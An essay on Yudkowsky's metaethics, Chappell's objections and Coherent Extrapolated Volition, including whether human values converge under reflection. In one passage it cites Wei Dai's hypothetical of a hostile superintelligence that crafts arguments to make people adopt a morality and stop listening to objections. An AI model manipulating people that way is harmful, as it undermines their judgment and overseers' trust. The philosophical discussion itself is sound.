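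A reader complained that this begs the question, because Chappell had replaced intelligent people, who we know disagree about abortion, with omniscient people, whom nobody has ever met. The complaint is fair, but the way we translate moral words gives Chappell some independent support. In the comments on Roko's LessWrong post *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, Yudkowsky had said that humans don't disagree about morality with the Babyeaters, fictional aliens who think it right to eat babies. He said that a computer had mistranslated an alien word as "morality", and that with a better translation both sides would agree about what is moral and about what is "babyeating". A commenter applied the same reasoning to Spaniards. If they cared more about family duty than we do and less about freedom, nobody would conclude that *ética* means something other than "ethics".

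We seem to translate a moral word by how people use it to praise, blame and decide how to live, not by checking whether its users value the same things. Yudkowsky could answer that Spanish and English speakers would agree after enough reflection, so a Spanish-English dictionary translates their moral words correctly. But then whether the translation is correct depends on the outcome of reflection that nobody has carried out.

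Yudkowsky also conceded more in 2011 than in 2008. Describing his position in standard philosophical terms, he wrote that moral propositions are true or false, but that people who say "should" are not all talking about the same facts, which creates "the illusion of disagreement". How often this happens is an empirical question. If people would mostly agree after learning more, his theory can count most moral arguments as real disagreements, but neither he nor his critics had evidence that settled whether they would.

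### Whether our deepest values could be wrong

Chappell objects that Yudkowsky's theory makes it too easy to know that one's own fundamental values are right. If my fundamental values determine what "right" refers to, I can be certain that they are right just by understanding the theory. In the same way, anyone who knew that the bar near Paris set the length of the meter could know, without measuring it, that the bar was a meter long. But people can sensibly wonder whether their fundamental values are right, so Chappell infers that the theory has the wrong concept of rightness.

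Yudkowsky's defenders answered that people don't know what their fundamental values are. One of them granted that a simple mind with full access to its own code could be certain of acting rightly, in its own sense of the word, but said this certainty would be useless to humans, who deceive themselves and find their values more complicated the more they think about them. Chappell replied that this missed his point. On Yudkowsky's theory, I could be certain that my fundamental values are right even if I had no idea what they were and so couldn't be certain that justice, for example, is right. Chappell found even this much infallibility implausible.

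"By Which It May Be Judged" contains the material for a better reply. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote out the whole condition for rightness, readers would still feel that Moore's question was open, because people can't read their own source code and the written version would not be in the form their brains use. The same explanation applies to Chappell's case. "Whatever I fundamentally value" describes my values from the outside, so I might feel that it makes sense to doubt them even if the doubt could never be correct.

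Chappell thinks the doubt makes sense. The error would have to run through all my values, so that no amount of reflection could reveal it. Subhan's question about the stone tablet makes such an error look empty, since it is hard to see what my values would be failing to match. But we have no trouble attributing such an error to the committed killer, who would reflect forever and still want to kill. It seems arbitrary to say that he can be wrong in this way and we can't. Yudkowsky would answer that we are judging the killer by our standard, the only one we have, and that our own values pass it. That is consistent, but the killer could make the same argument about us in his own language.

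### What preferences have to do with it

Chappell's remaining objection is that preferences should play no part in determining what "right" refers to. He takes it for granted that "right" does not mean "what I want". Yudkowsky agrees, but uses the speaker's wants to explain why the word has the meaning it does. Chappell finds this just as implausible, and says a properly objective theory would not use wants at all.

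A reader asked whether this begged the question, and taken alone it nearly does. It works better as a diagnosis of the other two problems, that the killer speaks truly and that my deepest values can't be wrong. Both arise because the speaker's values determine what "right" refers to.

The most direct reply to Chappell is that nothing outside our minds could determine what is right. One commenter argued that information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as human beings, and that many possible minds don't contain it. If so, no theory can supply what Chappell asks for.

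Yudkowsky replies by separating two questions. The first is what caused people to care about saving babies, and the answer involves human brains. The second is what makes it right to save a baby, and the answer involves the baby's life and happiness, not what humans prefer. He compared this to a heap of five pebbles. Five is prime no matter who looks at the heap, just as Arbital's six apples are six. He had earlier invented the Pebblesorters, creatures who care about making prime heaps as we care about morality. We can agree with them about which heaps are prime without wanting to build any. He thinks the paperclip maximizer could likewise agree with us about what is right without wanting to do it.

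The comparison shows that a fact can be independent of anyone's preferences even though preferences explain our interest in it, but it doesn't show why the facts that interest us deserve the name "right". Facts about which plan produces the most paperclips are just as independent of what anyone wants. Yudkowsky answered in 2012 that when we ask whether life is *really* better than paperclips, "better" again refers to our own ranking, which places life above paperclips.

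Morality also differs from arithmetic in how far people agree on axioms. A commenter pointed out that almost everyone accepts the same axioms for the counting numbers, which is good evidence that we are all talking about the same thing. People who argue about morality have no agreed axioms, and they disagree about how to weigh pain against pleasure, or one person's agony against a small annoyance to many. Mathematicians face hard questions too, but they can usually tell that they are trying to answer the same question.

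Some philosophers would deny that we have to choose between human values and a tablet in the sky. Derek Parfit, in the third volume of *On What Matters*, compares moral truths with mathematical ones, as Yudkowsky does, and denies that they add anything mysterious to the universe. But for Parfit, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. He accepts that some people will never respond to such reasons, so pointing to a mind that no argument would move doesn't refute him. A LessWrong reader who reviewed the book in August 2026 understood Parfit's position better by the end but did not find his positive case strong. The reviewer dwelt on the problem of coincidence that Subhan had raised, and quoted Yudkowsky's advice about the child on the train tracks, which someone on either side could follow.

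### Why not error theory?

Chappell advised readers to become error theorists if they find independent moral facts too spooky. He argued that even if nothing in the universe could supply an objective standard, that is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory, because error theorists already accept that nothing could.

A reader replied that when children find out who has been leaving the coins, we could say they learn that the tooth fairy is their mother. Chappell answered that they learn there is no tooth fairy. He thought saying that morality exists "as a computation" was a lot like saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother". He made a similar comparison with people who say that God is love and conclude that God exists. In his view, they have changed the subject, and it would be more honest for them to call themselves atheists.

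The reader responded that people often keep using a word for something after it loses a feature that once seemed important. Many people would still call a flying car without wheels a car. "Atom" is a better example, because the word originally meant something that can't be divided, and physicists kept using it after they had divided one. So the disagreement is about which of our beliefs about morality we could give up and still be talking about morality.

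Morality seems closer to the atom than to the tooth fairy, because Yudkowsky's theory keeps most of our everyday moral judgments, while hardly anything we believed about the fairy is true without magic. But the theory gives up the idea that the killer is mistaken by a standard that applies to him whether or not he cares about it. Chappell thinks people mean to claim this when they call something wrong, and someone who shares his sense of the word should take his advice.

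### Realism, relativism and the labels

Roko's *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions* begins with Toby Ord's complaint that many posts on LessWrong gave almost no chance to the combination of moral realism and simple values. Ord thought these non-experts were very overconfident and at odds with expert opinion, and he cited a survey of philosophers. The 2020 edition of that survey supports him. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26% accepted or leaned toward anti-realism.

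This is a reasonable warning to anyone who thinks that realism is silly. It is less relevant to Yudkowsky, because it isn't clear whether he is a realist. A more detailed question, which 1,024 philosophers answered, divided them differently. About 32% favored naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27% favored non-naturalism. Another 21% chose constructivism, which holds roughly that moral truths depend on what people would accept from some suitable standpoint. Only 5% chose error theory, the position Chappell recommended to naturalists. Yudkowsky's theory has something in common with both naturalist realism and constructivism.

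Roko argued that Yudkowsky's view behaves like anti-realism, whatever Yudkowsky calls it. He contrasted it with "strong" moral realism, which holds that nearly all beings with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree about what state the universe ought to be in. On Yudkowsky's view, aliens have no reason to arrive at our list of values, and learning how we came by ours would not lead them to change theirs. All of this is true, but Parfit, a realist, doesn't predict universal agreement either, so predicting it can't be what separates realists from everyone else.

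1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Error Theory* (2014) gives a more ordinary test. Realists hold that abusing children for fun would be wrong even if everyone thought it was right. Yudkowsky's theory passes, because "wrong" still refers to the same thing when we describe a world where everyone approves of abuse. He still preferred to call himself a cognitivist, because "realism" can also suggest something cosmic that compels every agent to obey.

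A commenter called komponisto agreed with Yudkowsky that "right" is a rigid designator and that changing human beings would not change what is right. But komponisto objected that the word still refers to one highly specific computation among a vast number of possible ones, and that Yudkowsky had found it by looking at human brains and deciding to preserve what was there. Since no neutral argument could lead Babyeaters or Pebblesorters to care about that computation, komponisto thought the view was relativist.

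Yudkowsky replied that he would be a relativist if he believed baby-eating would be right if we wanted to do it, but he did not believe that. In his view, whether humans find certain considerations compelling is no part of what makes an act right. komponisto agreed, and said that humans are involved one level up, when someone decides which considerations count as moral justifications. An AI could follow a moral program that never mentions humans, but its programmers would still have had to consult their own brains to write it. Yudkowsky said his critics had still completely missed one point. Yet komponisto's description is very close to Chappell's reconstruction, which Yudkowsky later said sounded good to him.

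Whether this counts as relativism depends on what we take to be relative. Yudkowsky can deny that the truth of a moral claim depends on the standards of a person or group. Human standards determine which claim the sentence "Murder is wrong" expresses, but they don't make that claim true. So on this view, an act doesn't become right just because a society approves of it. But the view doesn't give us common ground with the committed killer, because he would be using "right" correctly in his own language, just as we would in ours.

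## Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the problem of several answers

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should act on what humanity's wishes would agree on if people knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky published it four years before he explained what he took "right" to mean, so the proposal can't have come from the metaethics posts, though they do give a reason to think it would lead to the right result.

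### From requests to volitions

Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A, as he asked, wouldn't get him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and "extrapolation" for figuring that out.

In this case the extrapolation requires only one fact. It would require far more if Fred were a hunter-gatherer and the question were what code an AI should run. Fred would need years of education, and the different people he might become would probably write different programs. Still, some of his present wishes are relevant. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never heard of such things.

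CEV applies this to everyone. It is what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's about the boxes, and thinking faster accounts for plans he would prefer after another week of thought.

The clause about the people we wished we were deals with desires we would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect his mind finds that his real motive is hatred, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of his volition. Under the clause about growing up together, the AI should model how people would influence one another, rather than what each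 would conclude alone.

In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Mike Blume asked whether extrapolation would turn a father against genital cutting for his daughter, or persuade a thief that he shouldn't have Blume's iPod. Yudkowsky told him to imagine, at the very least, a father who knew both of his daughter's possible lives as though he had lived them, and a thief who had read the whole Library of Congress. Another commenter pointed out that women who have undergone the procedure are often the ones who carry it out. The reply was that these women don't know the true difference between the two lives, which is correct, since each has lived only one of them. But the same reply could be given whatever actual people think, so predictions about fully informed people are very hard to test.

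### What happens when wishes conflict

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm and clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a slight and confused preference among 60%.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI more hesitant. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you wouldn't want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now.

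All of them count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If human wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess, so that the project fails "visibly and safely".

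TGGP doubted that a volition of humanity made sense, and cited Arrow's impossibility theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Another commenter replied that the theorem covers rules that use only the order in which people rank things, whereas an AI that reads minds could also use how strongly they feel. This gets around the theorem, but the AI would then have to compare the strength of different people's wishes, and economists and philosophers have long argued about such comparisons.

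### Meaning, estimate and design

The computation in *The Meaning of Right* includes arguments we haven't heard, so our present values only approximate an ideal, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Yudkowsky notes that this leads to the idea of "construing an extrapolated volition" but leaves that for another post. Coherent Extrapolated Volition is a procedure that might find the ideal that the metaethics defines.

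Three claims are easy to confuse here. The claim about meaning is that "right" refers to this computation. The claim about evidence is that extrapolating human minds is the best way to estimate the computation's output. The claim about engineering is that someone should build an AI to act on that estimate.

You can accept the claim about meaning without the claim about evidence. One commenter imagined magic that rewrites large parts of everybody's brain overnight. What is right would stay the same, because our word refers to the old computation, but nobody could discover it by studying people anymore. Even without magic, if "right" refers to where my own values lead when I say it, humanity's agreement is a good guide to what is right only if other people's values are a lot like mine. Yudkowsky thought there was "much cause to hope" that they are.

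Someone could also believe that extrapolation is the best moral evidence we could have and still not want a machine to act on it, because we might never notice if the extrapolation went wrong. Yudkowsky applies a similar rule to humans. He says a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. He thinks AI calls for different precautions. In *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, a LessWrong reader suggested training an AI to grasp its designer's ideals much as one might train it to read handwriting, and having it ask whenever it was unsure. Another reader objected that if you have to answer the AI's questions, you have already done something wrong. But someone worried about undetected errors would want the AI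 to ask them.

The engineering claim doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's account of meaning either. A commenter called Unknown argued that everyone was morally obliged to stop Yudkowsky from programming an AI, because it would carry out his personal morality, which couldn't be identical to anyone else's. Sebastian Hagen replied that he saw no real chance of getting people to accept an AI that served only his own values, and would rather have an acceptable compromise than see civilization destroyed. An error theorist or a follower of Parfit could support CEV for the same reason. Yudkowsky never meant to give an AI his own list of goods. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he rejects the idea of an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy, and cites both the metaethics posts and the 2004 paper in support.

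"Mirrors and Paintings", posted on 23 August 2008, connects the metaethics with the design of CEV. LessWrong's summary, reprinted in a later rerun of the post, describes CEV as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them, which should work better than programming morality by hand because we aren't smart enough to do that accurately. Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* identifies the same difficulty as the obstacle to building an AI that wants what we want. The post's title suggests that a mirror might be better because it shows details of a room that its maker never noticed, whereas a painter has to notice every detail to get the picture right.

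Yudkowsky can therefore say that an AI should study human brains and also that human opinion doesn't make anything right, just as people can rely on a calculator without inferring that arithmetic is about calculators. But what the AI does depends on whose brains it studies. If the Pebblesorters built the same program and pointed it at themselves, it would presumably make prime heaps. On Yudkowsky's theory, it would then be following their values accurately, but its results would give them no information about what is right.

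One LessWrong reader thought this exposed a missing argument. The reader said Yudkowsky argues that human morality is humanity's CEV but never defends the general principle that any being's morality is that being's own CEV. Without that principle, in the reader's view, he has told us which moral standard to use, which is ethics, but not what makes something a moral standard, which is metaethics. Another commenter doubted that Yudkowsky accepted even the claim about humans, and considered CEV the most workable approximation to morality proposed so far.

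Yudkowsky couldn't accept the general principle as the reader worded it, because he thinks the Babyeaters have no morality of their own, only babyeating. But he does need a similar principle, that if a word guides a creature's choices the way "should" guides ours, it refers to where that creature's values would lead after reflection. His account of planning gives this some support, because the marks inside the child-saving machine get their meaning from the outcome it plans backward from. But the example can't support the part about reflection, which CEV relies on, because the machine is never given an argument.

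### When the order of the arguments matters

A commenter named Marcello doubted that reflection leads to a definite answer, even for one person. The arguments you come to trust might depend on the order in which you heard them or the mood you were in. When parts of your mind conflict over a dilemma, which one wins might depend on whether you had just had coffee. Marcello asked what we should do if a person's reflection could lead to several different answers, or to none.

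A small example shows why this matters. Anna has savings that could pay for her daughter's education or for malaria treatment for other people's children, and she can't decide whether family should come first. There are two arguments she might hear:

- The pain argument says that a stranger's child suffers just as much as her own would, so distance can't matter.
- The love argument says that to love someone is to put them first, and that a rule against doing so has left love out.

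If Anna hears the pain argument first, it convinces her and makes her suspicious of excuses for favoritism. When the love argument comes along, it sounds like one of those excuses. If she hears the love argument first, it convinces her instead, and the pain argument later strikes her as a cold abstraction. Write U for her undecided state, S for treating strangers equally and F for putting family first. The two histories are then:

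pain, then love: U → S → S

love, then pain: U → F → F

In both cases Anna has heard both arguments, and hearing them again won't change her mind. There is no single answer to what she would value if she had heard everything, so on Yudkowsky's definition there may be no fact about how she should spend the money.

He could reply that Anna hasn't heard everything, because she doesn't know that the other order would have led her to the opposite view. Learning this might well make her doubt her view. But it might only put her back in U, and then her reflection has no end point.

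Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that a Friendly AI should act where coherence exists and not act where it doesn't. Both versions of Anna would save the child on the tracks, and neither would burn the money, so the AI would have some shared judgments to act on. Wei Dai, a programmer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why anyone should expect even that much agreement. He imagined a hostile superintelligence that designs an argument to make you adopt some morality and then stop listening to objections. If it could make other people adopt other moralities in the same way, human reflection might lead to almost any morality.

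Yudkowsky could rule out that argument the way he rules out the drug, as an improper means of changing someone's mind, but he would then need to explain which arguments are proper. Dai's other point is harder to answer. Human minds didn't evolve to hear every possible moral argument, so if most people's reflections did reach the same conclusion, that might be an accident, and the conclusion could be voluntary extinction. Dai asked whether Yudkowsky would then let the AI go ahead. Anyone who says no is using present values to judge the result of extrapolation, and so wants more from it than agreement.

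### If "right" refers to nothing

In 2011 Dai used this problem to object to Yudkowsky's account of meaning. If a typical person's morality fails to cohere when extrapolated, then on that account "right" refers to nothing, and "it's right for me to save that child" is an empty sentence. Dai was sure that he would mean something by it even then. He had no theory of his own, but he thought the correct one must do at least as well as his current preferences, and that a theory on which "right" refers to nothing does worse.

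A reader replied that it isn't stupid for an AI to do nothing when extrapolation fails, because people could still rely on their ordinary minds. This is a good defense of the design, but it doesn't help the theory of meaning, since a speaker who says "right" has no programmer to consult. Yudkowsky could stipulate that the word refers to our present values when extrapolation fails, but then nobody could be wrong about their values in the cases where they are most confused.

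Total failure seems unlikely, however. In a later LessWrong debate about CEV, a defender told a critic who denied that human values cohere to send over all the money in his bank account. The critic answered that he could want to keep his money now whatever an idealized version of himself would want. That is a fair reply, but it is hard to believe that *no* present preference would survive reflection. Partial failure, as with Anna, is more plausible, and the theory can accommodate it by treating "right" as a vague word. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet some men are definitely bald. Similarly, an act could be definitely right, as saving the child would be, if every reasonable course of reflection approves of it, and neither right nor wrong if they disagree. But the theory would then probably give the fewest definite answers to the questions people argue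 over most.

About a decade after Marcello's comment, a reader called orthonormal answered it differently. He agreed that slightly different versions of the procedure might lead an AI to different results. In one version he described, a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, live together comfortably and discuss what the AI should do until a large supermajority supports a plan. He would be content with a random choice among such procedures, and remarked that having many answers "doesn't mean paperclipping is as good an answer as any". He admitted that he had no ready answer if most of the procedures never produce a plan.

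This is sensible advice about what to build, because if several futures would all be wonderful, it matters much less which one we get. But it doesn't tell us which of them is *right*, and orthonormal must first use his present judgment to decide which procedures belong in the draw, as Dai would expect.

### Choosing how to idealize

Joe Carlsmith generalized this difficulty in his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values." Someone who wants to follow the values of their idealized self has to say which idealized self they mean. It could be one who thinks for a thousand years, has a much larger brain, or has lived many other lives, and these selves might disagree. Asking the idealized self to choose assumes that we have already picked one, while asking the present self gives the final say to someone who hasn't been idealized.

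Carlsmith had been inclined to accept a view of this type, and he still accepts a modest part of it. People can make mistakes about how to get what they already value. They can also choose to treat a hypothetical self's opinion as authoritative, much as they might defer to a trusted adviser, but the hypothetical self can't make that choice for them.

Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem in 2004, since his definition of CEV says the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we wish it to. This is the same kind of loop as in his metaethics, and he would presumably defend it the same way, by saying that we have to start from the minds we have. The defense works if different sensible starting points lead to roughly the same result. If they don't, our wishes about how to extrapolate may be as divided as the wishes we hoped to extrapolate.

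Whether human values have a single end point on reflection is still in dispute. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* states flatly that they do not. By contrast, *Dialogue*, a recent exchange with the AI researcher known as davidad, opens with the thesis that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a natural concept of what it is to be good. If very different minds kept arriving at the same concept, that would be some evidence for a common end point. Language models are a weak test, because they learn from human writing and may agree with one another for that reason.

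Dai still thinks the prior question is open. In a recent discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that we seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should be done. The breakthrough would have to identify the right way to reflect on our values and be convincing enough for everyone to agree with it.
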